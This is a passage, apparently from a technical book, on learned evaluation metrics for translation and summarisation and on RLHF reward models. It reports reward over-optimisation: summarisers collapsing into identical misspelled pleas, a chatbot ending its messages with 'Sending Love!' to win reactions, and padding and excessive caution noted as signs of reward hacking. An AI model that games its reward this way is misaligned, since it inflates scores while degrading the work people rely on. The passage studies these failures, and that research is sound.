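If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.625 means that BLEURT ordered about 81% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% for BLEU. Most of the improvement seems to come from the language model rather than the ratings, since BERTScore achieves much of it without using any ratings. On the noisier 2018 data, BLEURT's correlation was 0.356 and BLEU's was 0.228.

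Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, give an example of what the vectors add. The reference translation of a Russian sentence mentioned a discussion of "recent" scientific achievements. One system wrote "modern scientific breakthroughs" and another wrote "the latest scientific breakthroughs". "Latest" is closer in meaning to "recent", and BLEURT can reward it for that, but BLEU can't because neither word matches the reference.

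They also found that BLEURT was sometimes too sensitive to rare words like surnames. In a sentence they constructed about a basketball coach, changing only a player's surname from one wrong name to another changed the score considerably.

### Summarisers trained on a learned reward

A metric that tracks human ratings better might also be a better training target. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an existing collection of 2,500 summaries rated by crowdworkers. The collection covered 500 news articles, each with a reference summary and summaries by four systems. The researchers trained a small network, with BERT's vectors as its input, to score a summary using the article but no reference summary.

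On articles held out from training, the network's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.505 with the human ratings, compared with 0.290 for ROUGE-1. Böhm and colleagues argue that overall correlation isn't quite the right test of a reward, because training depends mostly on telling the best summaries from mediocre ones, so they also checked which summaries each metric scored as good. The raters agreed with 56% of the network's choices and 39% of ROUGE-1's. The network did slightly better when trained to choose the better of two summaries than when trained to predict ratings directly.

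The researchers then trained a system that picks sentences from an article and rephrases them, once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned score. Three people rated the results for 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 (× 100) | ROUGE-L (× 100) | Human score | Articles where it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Learned score | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 15 |

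The learned reward also cut the number of summaries with redundant sentences from six to two. In a second test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles, each summary made entirely of sentences copied from the article. A system trained on the learned reward scored 2.52, while one trained on ROUGE scored 1.66 despite having higher ROUGE scores. Those two systems differed in more than their rewards, so the first test better isolates the effect of the reward, even though it used only 20 articles.

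In both tests the system had little room to exploit the reward's mistakes. The reward affected only which human-written sentences the system picked. A separate component, which the reward didn't train, did the rephrasing, and the researchers capped the length of the rephrased summaries. This setup couldn't produce the broken fragments that Paulus and colleagues got from training on ROUGE. The experiment shows that the learned score was better than ROUGE at choosing sentences, but not that a model can safely maximise it while writing freely.

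### Translation systems trained on BLEURT

Shu and colleagues gave the system more freedom. Their translation models wrote every word themselves, and BLEURT was the reward. For each source sentence, beam search produced ten candidate translations. BLEURT scored all ten, and training adjusted the model to favour the best over the worst:

L = max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst)), with m = α · (R(best) − R(worst))

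Here s is the translation model's score for a candidate, R is the BLEURT score, and α is a constant. The loss is zero once the model scores the best candidate higher than the other by at least the margin m. Comparing only two candidates saves memory, which matters when both the translation model and the metric are large networks.

| Translation into English from | BLEU before (× 100) | BLEU after (× 100) | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
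|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

By the usual reading of BLEU, the Japanese system had been badly damaged. To check, Shu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese with those of the original systems. There were 50 sentences per language, with three workers for each. The workers judged adequacy, fluency and coverage, meaning how much of the original's information survived. They mostly worked from the reference, since few of them could read the source. These are the majority verdicts for the three languages together, including a version trained on BLEU:

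| Compared with the original system | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained, adequacy | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| BLEURT-trained, fluency | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| BLEURT-trained, coverage | 23% | 60% | 17% |
| BLEU-trained, adequacy | 26% | 57% | 16% |
| BLEU-trained, fluency | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| BLEU-trained, coverage | 22% | 63% | 16% |

Coverage improved in all three languages, and Shu and colleagues call this a clear sign that training on BLEURT helps, but the evidence is weaker than that. With about 150 sentences, 23% against 17% is roughly 35 wins to 25 losses, a gap that chance could easily produce. When each version was compared with the original system, the BLEU-trained one did at least as well as the BLEURT-trained one on adequacy and about as well on coverage. It lost narrowly on both when workers compared the two directly.

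The better-supported finding is that the translations did not get much worse. For Japanese, BLEU dropped by 8 points, and the new translations differed from the old ones by about 12 tokens in sentences that averaged 26 words. Yet workers rated the new translations better about as often as worse on all three questions. The researchers also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen, and judged 25 to be better and 5 to be worse.

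Training on BLEURT can also lead models to produce absurd translations with high scores, according to a 2023 experiment by Yan and colleagues cited in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025). Shu and colleagues usually trained for just one or two passes through the data, which may have kept their models from reaching that point.

### Raising a score without training

A developer can also raise a metric's score without changing the translation model, by generating several translations and keeping the one that scores highest. With a metric such as COMETKiwi, which needs no reference, the developer only has to score the candidates and sort them, which researchers call reranking.

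COMET-22 and BLEURT need a reference, and a system in use doesn't have one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by using the candidates as references for each other. Each candidate's score is its average against the rest:

score(h) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ M(h, r)

The sum runs over the other N − 1 candidates r, and M is the metric. Suppose a system has produced three translations, and a metric compares them as follows (the numbers are invented):

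| Candidate | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The drug did not cut strokes | – | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2. The medicine failed to prevent strokes | 0.8 | – | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 3. The drug did cut strokes | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.40 |

The program outputs the first candidate. The idea is that a model's mistakes tend to differ from one sample to the next, so a translation that resembles many of the others is more likely to be right. The empty translations from the section on next-token prediction would do badly because they resemble nothing else in the pool.

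Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred translations from minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding to those from greedy search or nucleus sampling. But MBR uses a metric to select the output, so that metric is a poor measure of how much the output improved.

### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues call this problem metric interference, which they define as using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. They had a 7-billion-parameter translation model produce 20 candidates for each passage and compared MBR under four metrics with greedy search. These are some of the English-to-Chinese results, with all scores multiplied by 100:

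| Method | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Each learned metric gave its highest score to the translations selected with it. The gain of 1.16 on COMET-22 would normally mean that people preferred the new system more than 90% of the time. But BLEU and chrF fell by about 4 points, and even BLEURT dropped slightly. A developer can't tell from these scores whether the translations are better, or by how much.

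The researchers then compared scores for individual passages. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, COMET-22 and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of passages. With MBR on COMET-22, the figure was about 63%, and many of the remaining passages scored higher on COMET-22 and lower on chrF. Passages whose chrF score hadn't changed gained almost 2 COMET-22 points on average. The researchers found a similar distortion when they compared COMET-22 with human ratings from the 2024 competition, so flaws in chrF can't be the only cause.

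Pombal and colleagues found that building a system with one learned metric and evaluating it with another only partly corrects the inflated scores. When they picked translations with BLEURT and scored them with COMET-22, the COMET-22 scores were still too high relative to chrF, though by less than when COMET-22 was also used to pick the translations. In the other three language directions they studied, MBR with any of the learned metrics improved the scores on all the learned metrics.

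A simplified model shows why checking a metric's gains with a related metric falls short. Suppose a metric's score is the sum of the true quality, an error it shares with the related metric, and an error of its own. Picking the highest-scoring candidates raises all three. If each adds 1 point, the first metric shows a gain of 3, and the related metric shows a gain of 2 because it includes only the shared error. The true gain is 1. BLEURT and COMET-22 share errors because their developers trained similar networks on ratings from many of the same competitions, so their agreement partly reflects quality and partly reflects shared errors.

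Interference is milder when the metric is used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translated sentences out of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three learned metrics. Again, each metric gave the highest score to the model trained on its own selection. BLEU also rose, from 21.7 with random selection to between 23.1 and 26.2 with the metrics, so the filtering probably did help. The scores don't show which of the three filters was best.

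The researchers propose a correction that needs no new human ratings. A program learns to predict the affected metric's scores from other metrics, using translations from systems built without the affected metric. The predicted score then replaces the actual one for the system under suspicion. On data from the 2024 competition, this method ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. It depends on having other metrics that don't share the same errors.

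### The 2025 evaluation task

WMT holds a yearly competition for metrics alongside the one for translation systems. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. Twelve of the raters were general language models that the organisers simply prompted to score each translation. The organisers chose the source texts for their difficulty, using passages longer than a sentence from news, stories, social media posts and transcribed speech. Human raters used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two. They rated only the half of the passages that the systems had translated most differently.

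For whole systems, the measure was the soft pairwise accuracy described in the first section. For single texts, it was the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that a metric ordered as people had, with ties counted as right only if people had tied them too. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Metric | Type | Systems | Single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
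| GPT-4.1 | model judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | model judge (OpenAI's o3) | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | model judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | word vectors, fixed formula | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | learned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
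| Source-only probe | learned, ignores the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

At both levels, the learned metrics did worse than the overlap metrics they had been built to replace. The organisers suggest this may be because the passages were harder and longer, because there were fewer of them, or because the languages and quality varied more. They got nearly the same ranking when they repeated the system-level analysis with ordinary pairwise accuracy, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

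The probe in the last row helps to interpret the low scores for single texts. It gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it is right only when people tied, which must have been about 19% of the time. Guessing an order at random would then be right for about 40% of pairs. Claude 4 was right for 35%, yet it was excellent at ranking systems, which seems unlikely for a judge that is worse than chance on single texts. It probably often gave several translations the same round number. Such ties count as errors for single texts but matter much less in an average over hundreds of texts.

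Metric interference accounts for some of the learned metrics' poor showing. As the first section described, COMET-22's agreement with raters rose when the organisers left out the translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them on metrics. MetricX-25 and COMETKiwi improved too:

| Metric | All systems | Without probably tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
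| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Lavie and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't compare versions of a system using any metric used in its training. Pombal and colleagues' results suggest extending that advice to related metrics. But interference can't fully explain COMET-22's results. Even without the tuned systems, it only matched BLEU, and a metric trained on hundreds of thousands of ratings ought to do better than one that counts matching word sequences.

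Learned metrics did have an advantage with weaker references. In three language pairs, human raters ranked the reference translation in the middle of the translations they rated. BLEU's agreement with raters was 0.15 lower in these pairs than in five pairs where the reference ranked first, while COMET-22's was only 0.04 lower.

The organisers also worked out how far apart two systems' metric scores had to be for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. The gap had to be 3.0 points on BLEU (× 100) or 0.017 on COMET-22. They warn against using these figures in place of human evaluation or significance tests.

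Programs had to mark translation errors in one further task and correct them in another. The programs that marked errors did much worse than people, and most of the correction programs lowered the translations' average BLEURT score.

### Texts unlike the rated ones

A learned metric can only learn from the mistakes that appear in the ratings it is trained on. In 2025, several translation systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, a mistake that was new to the competition. For Serbian, some used the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, and raters gave many of these translations less than 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues scored how well each metric detected such failures, combining the share of failures it found with the share of translations it flagged that were failures. A second human rater scored 86%, Claude 4 scored 73%, COMET-22 scored 42%, and BLEU scored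 18%.

Other research teams contributed test sets to expose weaknesses in the metrics. One contained translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent text about something else. COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these high scores. Few real systems make this error, so it hardly affects a metric's correlation with human ratings, but a system trained to raise its score on the metric could learn to make it. Another set had pairs of translations that differed only in whether a worker was a man or a woman, which the original didn't specify. All the metrics the team analysed scored the two versions differently. They mostly favoured the male version, though often the female one for jobs such as nursing.

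Metrics struggle most with languages that have almost no ratings to learn from. In a fourth set, people rated 12,768 translations involving 11 pairs of African and European languages. Most metrics had a Spearman correlation with the ratings below 0.4, and the correlation was about 0.1 for Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. MetricX-25, the strongest learned metric, did about as well as chrF. Lavie and colleagues point out that trained metrics also tend to learn the average translation quality for each language in their training data. Such metrics are then likely to underrate a good translation into a language that past systems translated badly.

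### The 2026 evaluation task

WMT (2026) is difficult to compare with the previous year's task because it switched to contrastive ESA, covered 21 language pairs and changed how references were made. The organisers had people correct machine translations or generated references automatically, whereas professional translators had previously written them from scratch. A corrected machine translation keeps much of its original wording, so overlap metrics could score similar systems higher.

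Tencent's Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces the organisers' results for the eight language pairs they gave priority:

| Metric | Type | Systems | Single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | model judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | model judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | overlap | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| XCOMET-XXL | learned | 0.822 | 0.540 |
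| COMETKiwi | learned, no reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The best model judges now lead on single texts as well as on systems. Part of the change may come from the new measure for single texts, a Pearson correlation between score differences. It accounts for the size of a difference, so a judge that ties two nearly equal translations loses little. The models are also much stronger than those of 2025. Machine Translate lists the organisers' paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", so the advantage may not be limited to the largest commercial models.

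COMET-22 slightly outperformed chrF on single texts but was again worse at ranking systems. It had been trained on human ratings that were by then seven to nine years old, and the translations rated were far worse than those it was scoring.

Model judges are becoming targets too. Tencent built its own, TransRubric, partly to guide the development of its translation models, and used it as the main measure of their quality. Using the same Gemini model, TransRubric reached 0.744 on single texts, just ahead of the official entries. Tencent's largest new model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model from another Chinese company, by 2.5 points on TransRubric but by only 0.4 on a second judge. The difference could be a sign of interference. But the Tencent model's lead over Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was larger on the second judge, at 0.8 points against 0.5, so these scores alone don't show whether interference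 occurred.

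## Reward models trained on human preferences

BLEURT and COMET learn from ratings that translation researchers had already collected over many years. Nobody had a similar stock of ratings for the emails, essays and answers that people ask a chatbot to write. Developers therefore collect judgments of their own, usually by asking people which of two responses is better. Training then takes three steps:

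1. People read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one.
2. A program fits a reward model to these choices, so that the responses people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model to write responses that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

OpenAI used this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for the InstructGPT models in the section on next-token prediction.

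### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number for a whole response instead of a probability for each token. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the scores of two responses into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. If A and B score the same, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.37, or 73%. A 2-point gap gives 88%, and a 3-point gap gives 95%.

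The training loss for each comparison is −ln P(the response the person picked). The loss is 0.31 when that response scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so training raises the picked response's score relative to the other's.

Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to all of them would change nothing. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, that can mean every rater slightly favours A and sometimes picks B by mistake, or that 73% of raters strongly favour A and the rest strongly favour B. The data look the same in both cases, so the model assigns the same gap.

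In the third step, the language model's reward for a response is the reward model's score minus a penalty, which is the KL penalty from the section on training for BLEU and ROUGE, summed over the response's tokens. When the penalty's strength, β, is 0.05, a response that has become a million times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.69 points. The penalty keeps the model from writing the same thing every time and keeps its responses similar to the ones people compared, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. Dividing the penalty by β and averaging it over the model's own responses gives the KL divergence, which researchers use to measure how far training has moved the model.

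Developers can also skip the third step and use best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It works like the reranking of translations in the previous section. The KL divergence of its output from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for 8 responses and 5.2 for 512.

### OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested the whole method on summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their data came from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two-thirds of the posts were about relationships.

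An earlier study had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought were poor. To avoid this, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest raters. Raters first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Then they read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. The team collected 64,832 comparisons.

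People often disagreed. On one subset, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, two raters agreed on 72% of comparisons. Using the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one opinion per pair so it could cover more pairs.

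People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback reached about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries. Yet the feedback-trained models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the models trained only to imitate.

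The comparison isn't entirely fair to imitation. Stiennon and colleagues had raters spend thousands of hours comparing summaries, but didn't have the resources to have people spend as long writing excellent summaries to imitate. *LIMA* later showed how much a model can learn from good examples.

### How often each signal matched the raters

The researchers also checked how often various signals picked the same summary as a rater. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a signal could not do well just by recognising the better model. The first three columns are for Reddit posts and the last is for news articles:

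| Signal | 1.3B imitating model | 6.7B imitating model | 6.7B feedback-trained model | 6.7B imitating model, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| More copying from the post | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
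| Higher log probability (6.7B model) | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

The larger reward model agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with each other. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with feedback. Log probability's agreement with raters fell even further.

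Some of that drop occurred because the feedback-trained model's summaries were harder to tell apart. Agreement between raters also seems to have fallen, to 60.4%, although that figure rests on few shared comparisons and could be off by 6 points or more. The reward model still agreed with raters on 62.3% of these pairs, so the summaries had detectable differences that ROUGE missed.

The reward models had an advantage on Reddit posts because they had learned from the same team of raters. The news articles are a stricter test, since the models had seen no comparisons of news summaries. The larger model again did about as well as a person on them, but picking the longer summary also did fairly well.

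The reward model detected some errors that word matching largely misses. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the summary attributed the action to the wrong person, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how well the signals work as targets, not just how well they predict raters' choices. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post, kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on a reward model, and had people judge the selected summaries. Selection by ROUGE reached its best quality with fewer candidates than selection by the reward models, and its best was well below what any of the three reward models achieved. Selecting by ROUGE from even more candidates made the summaries worse.

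### Too much optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. Raters compared each summariser's output with summaries written by Reddit users. With light training, people liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further training, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell.

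The most heavily trained summariser, at a KL divergence of about 250, wrote nearly the same summary for every post. It summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by a complaint and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about old scars, a flatmate's rent and a Netflix-watching colleague contained the same misspellings, the word "compromise" and the same plea. The summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about.

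The plea for advice may have come from the data. Many Reddit posts about relationships ask for advice, so a summary that ends with a question is often faithful. But the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model still tended to score a summary higher when the researchers added "What should I do?" to it, even on a part of the site for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice.

These summaries are as strange as the fragments that Paulus and colleagues got by training on ROUGE. However, a developer can optimise further against a reward model than against ROUGE before the text becomes this strange, and gets better text along the way. The final summarisers in the study had a KL divergence of only 14 to 18 from their starting model.

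### The shape of the curve

Drawing such a curve accurately takes a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

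The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)
Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β, which is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty, describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak score. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

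With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n selection would go like this:

| Number of responses (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses. After 150, a developer would pay for more computing and get worse text.

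Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it held when they checked it on up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike any in the comparison data, and the link between score and quality is weaker for such responses. The identical Reddit summaries fit this explanation, since raters had never compared anything like them. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall, because higher scores would still mean better text on average. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an unrelated error with the same spread, both normally distributed. On average, half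 of a response's lead is then error, so a response that scores 2 points above average is 1 point better, and one that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better.

A 6-billion-parameter language model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but surprisingly, both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing methods.

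The "true" score in these experiments came from another reward model, and no person judged any of the responses. The metric interference described in the previous section could therefore affect this score too, since a trick that raised both scores would look like an improvement. Gold and proxy models were both built like GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may have a lot in common. People's opinion of the responses could therefore peak before the gold score does. The gold model's choices were also perfectly consistent, unlike those of raters who agree 72% of the time.

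Gao and colleagues measured how one model's scores diverge from another's as optimization increases. The Reddit experiment, which used human raters, confirms that quality rises and then falls, but it has far too few data points to confirm the formulas.

### More data and larger reward models

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, using a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation had much the same effect as stopping training early. A model trained with the penalty stopped earlier on the same curve and had no higher gold score at a given KL divergence than one trained without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a developer who can tell when to stop gains little from the penalty, and raising the peak gold score requires a better reward model.

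Reward models improve with more comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved steadily after that. Training on four times as many comparisons improved them a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve them.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data can buy. If people compare M pairs, they see at most 2M different responses, and their choices give no information about any others. The best a developer can do is find the best of those 2M. When quality is normally distributed, the best of a large group is only slightly better than the best of a small one, which leads to a limit:

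gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt. In the simplest case, where p is 1 and K is large, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by 38%.

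The formula also suggests a stopping point for optimisation, with K growing roughly in line with the logarithm of pM. Stopping earlier wastes data, and continuing further mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

To check the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the data for that model don't show which of the two fits better, but the data for the two larger models support √(ln M). The trend held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. However, they only selected or reweighted existing responses, and left tests with human preferences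 and actual training for later.

Larger reward models help too. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so the peak came later and was higher.

Making a reward model larger may not improve its judgment of everything people care about. *WorldPM* (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got better at spotting deceptive features as data and model size increased, and the larger ones also got better at questions with definite answers. They showed no such trend on tests of subjective preference. Those tests reflected the taste of a small number of people or AI systems, so part of what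 the larger models failed to learn may have been just those judges' habits.

### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and look at where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores. Suppose three reward models score two responses as follows (the numbers are invented):

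| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Response B | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

A weakness in the first model gives Response B much too high a score. A plain average of the three models' scores ranks B above A, because one large mistake can outweigh two sensible scores. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree, ranks A higher. Neither method helps if all three models make the same mistake, which is quite possible when they have learned from the same comparisons.

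Collecting new comparisons addresses the problem more directly. Once training has changed what a language model writes, people compare its new responses, and the developer retrains the reward model on the results. Stiennon and colleagues did this, and their final reward model learned from more than 8,000 comparisons in which both summaries came from models trained against the previous reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds should add β·d·ln k to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same from round to round.

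In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. After one round, strong optimisation pushed the gold score below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and none of their methods eliminated over-optimisation entirely.

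Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or averaging the reward models from different rounds. With a larger reward model, taking the lowest score from those reward models worked almost as well as pooling. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was safest, because a model that had learned to exploit one reward model rarely recovered under the next. Wolf and colleagues used very small models, with 410 million parameters for the language model and at most 160 million for the reward models, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a modern chatbot.

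### Human checks on newer methods

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Much of the newer work on remedies also uses a language model as the judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tries to filter information irrelevant to preference out of the reward model, and it measures progress by how often GPT-4 prefers the new model's responses. If GPT-4 favors some of the same superficial features as the reward model, this test will miss part of the damage.

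A few studies have checked their AI judges against people. For *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), two experts looked for signs that a chatbot was exploiting its reward model, such as padding, excessive caution or drifting from the request. GPT-4 agreed with them in 97.5% of cases. But the experts worked from fault descriptions the researchers had written beforehand, so the check covers only known kinds of failure.

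For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of its authors compared 200 of the trained model's responses with reference responses and judged which was better overall. One preferred the trained model's response in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the 68.5% for the judge, GPT-5-nano. Each agreed with the judge on about 75% of individual pairs, and they agreed with each other on 78%. These results support the judge's overall figure, but the 200 examples came from all stages of training mixed together, so they can't show whether people's preference peaked at the same point as the judge's.

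The largest test with real people comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would give a response a heart, called a Love reaction. Users do this for only about 0.1% of messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to increase Love reactions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions among live users.

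The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, but gave the Love score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. At a base rate of 0.1%, the larger gain amounts to about three extra Love reactions per 10,000 messages.

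The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. But the chatbot also became noticeably more bubbly, and with too much weight on the Love score, it began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation on a good note, so saying goodbye is an easy way to attract one. The scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. Both scores came from other reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether users found the answers less helpful.

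## Length, formatting and other features that reward models favour

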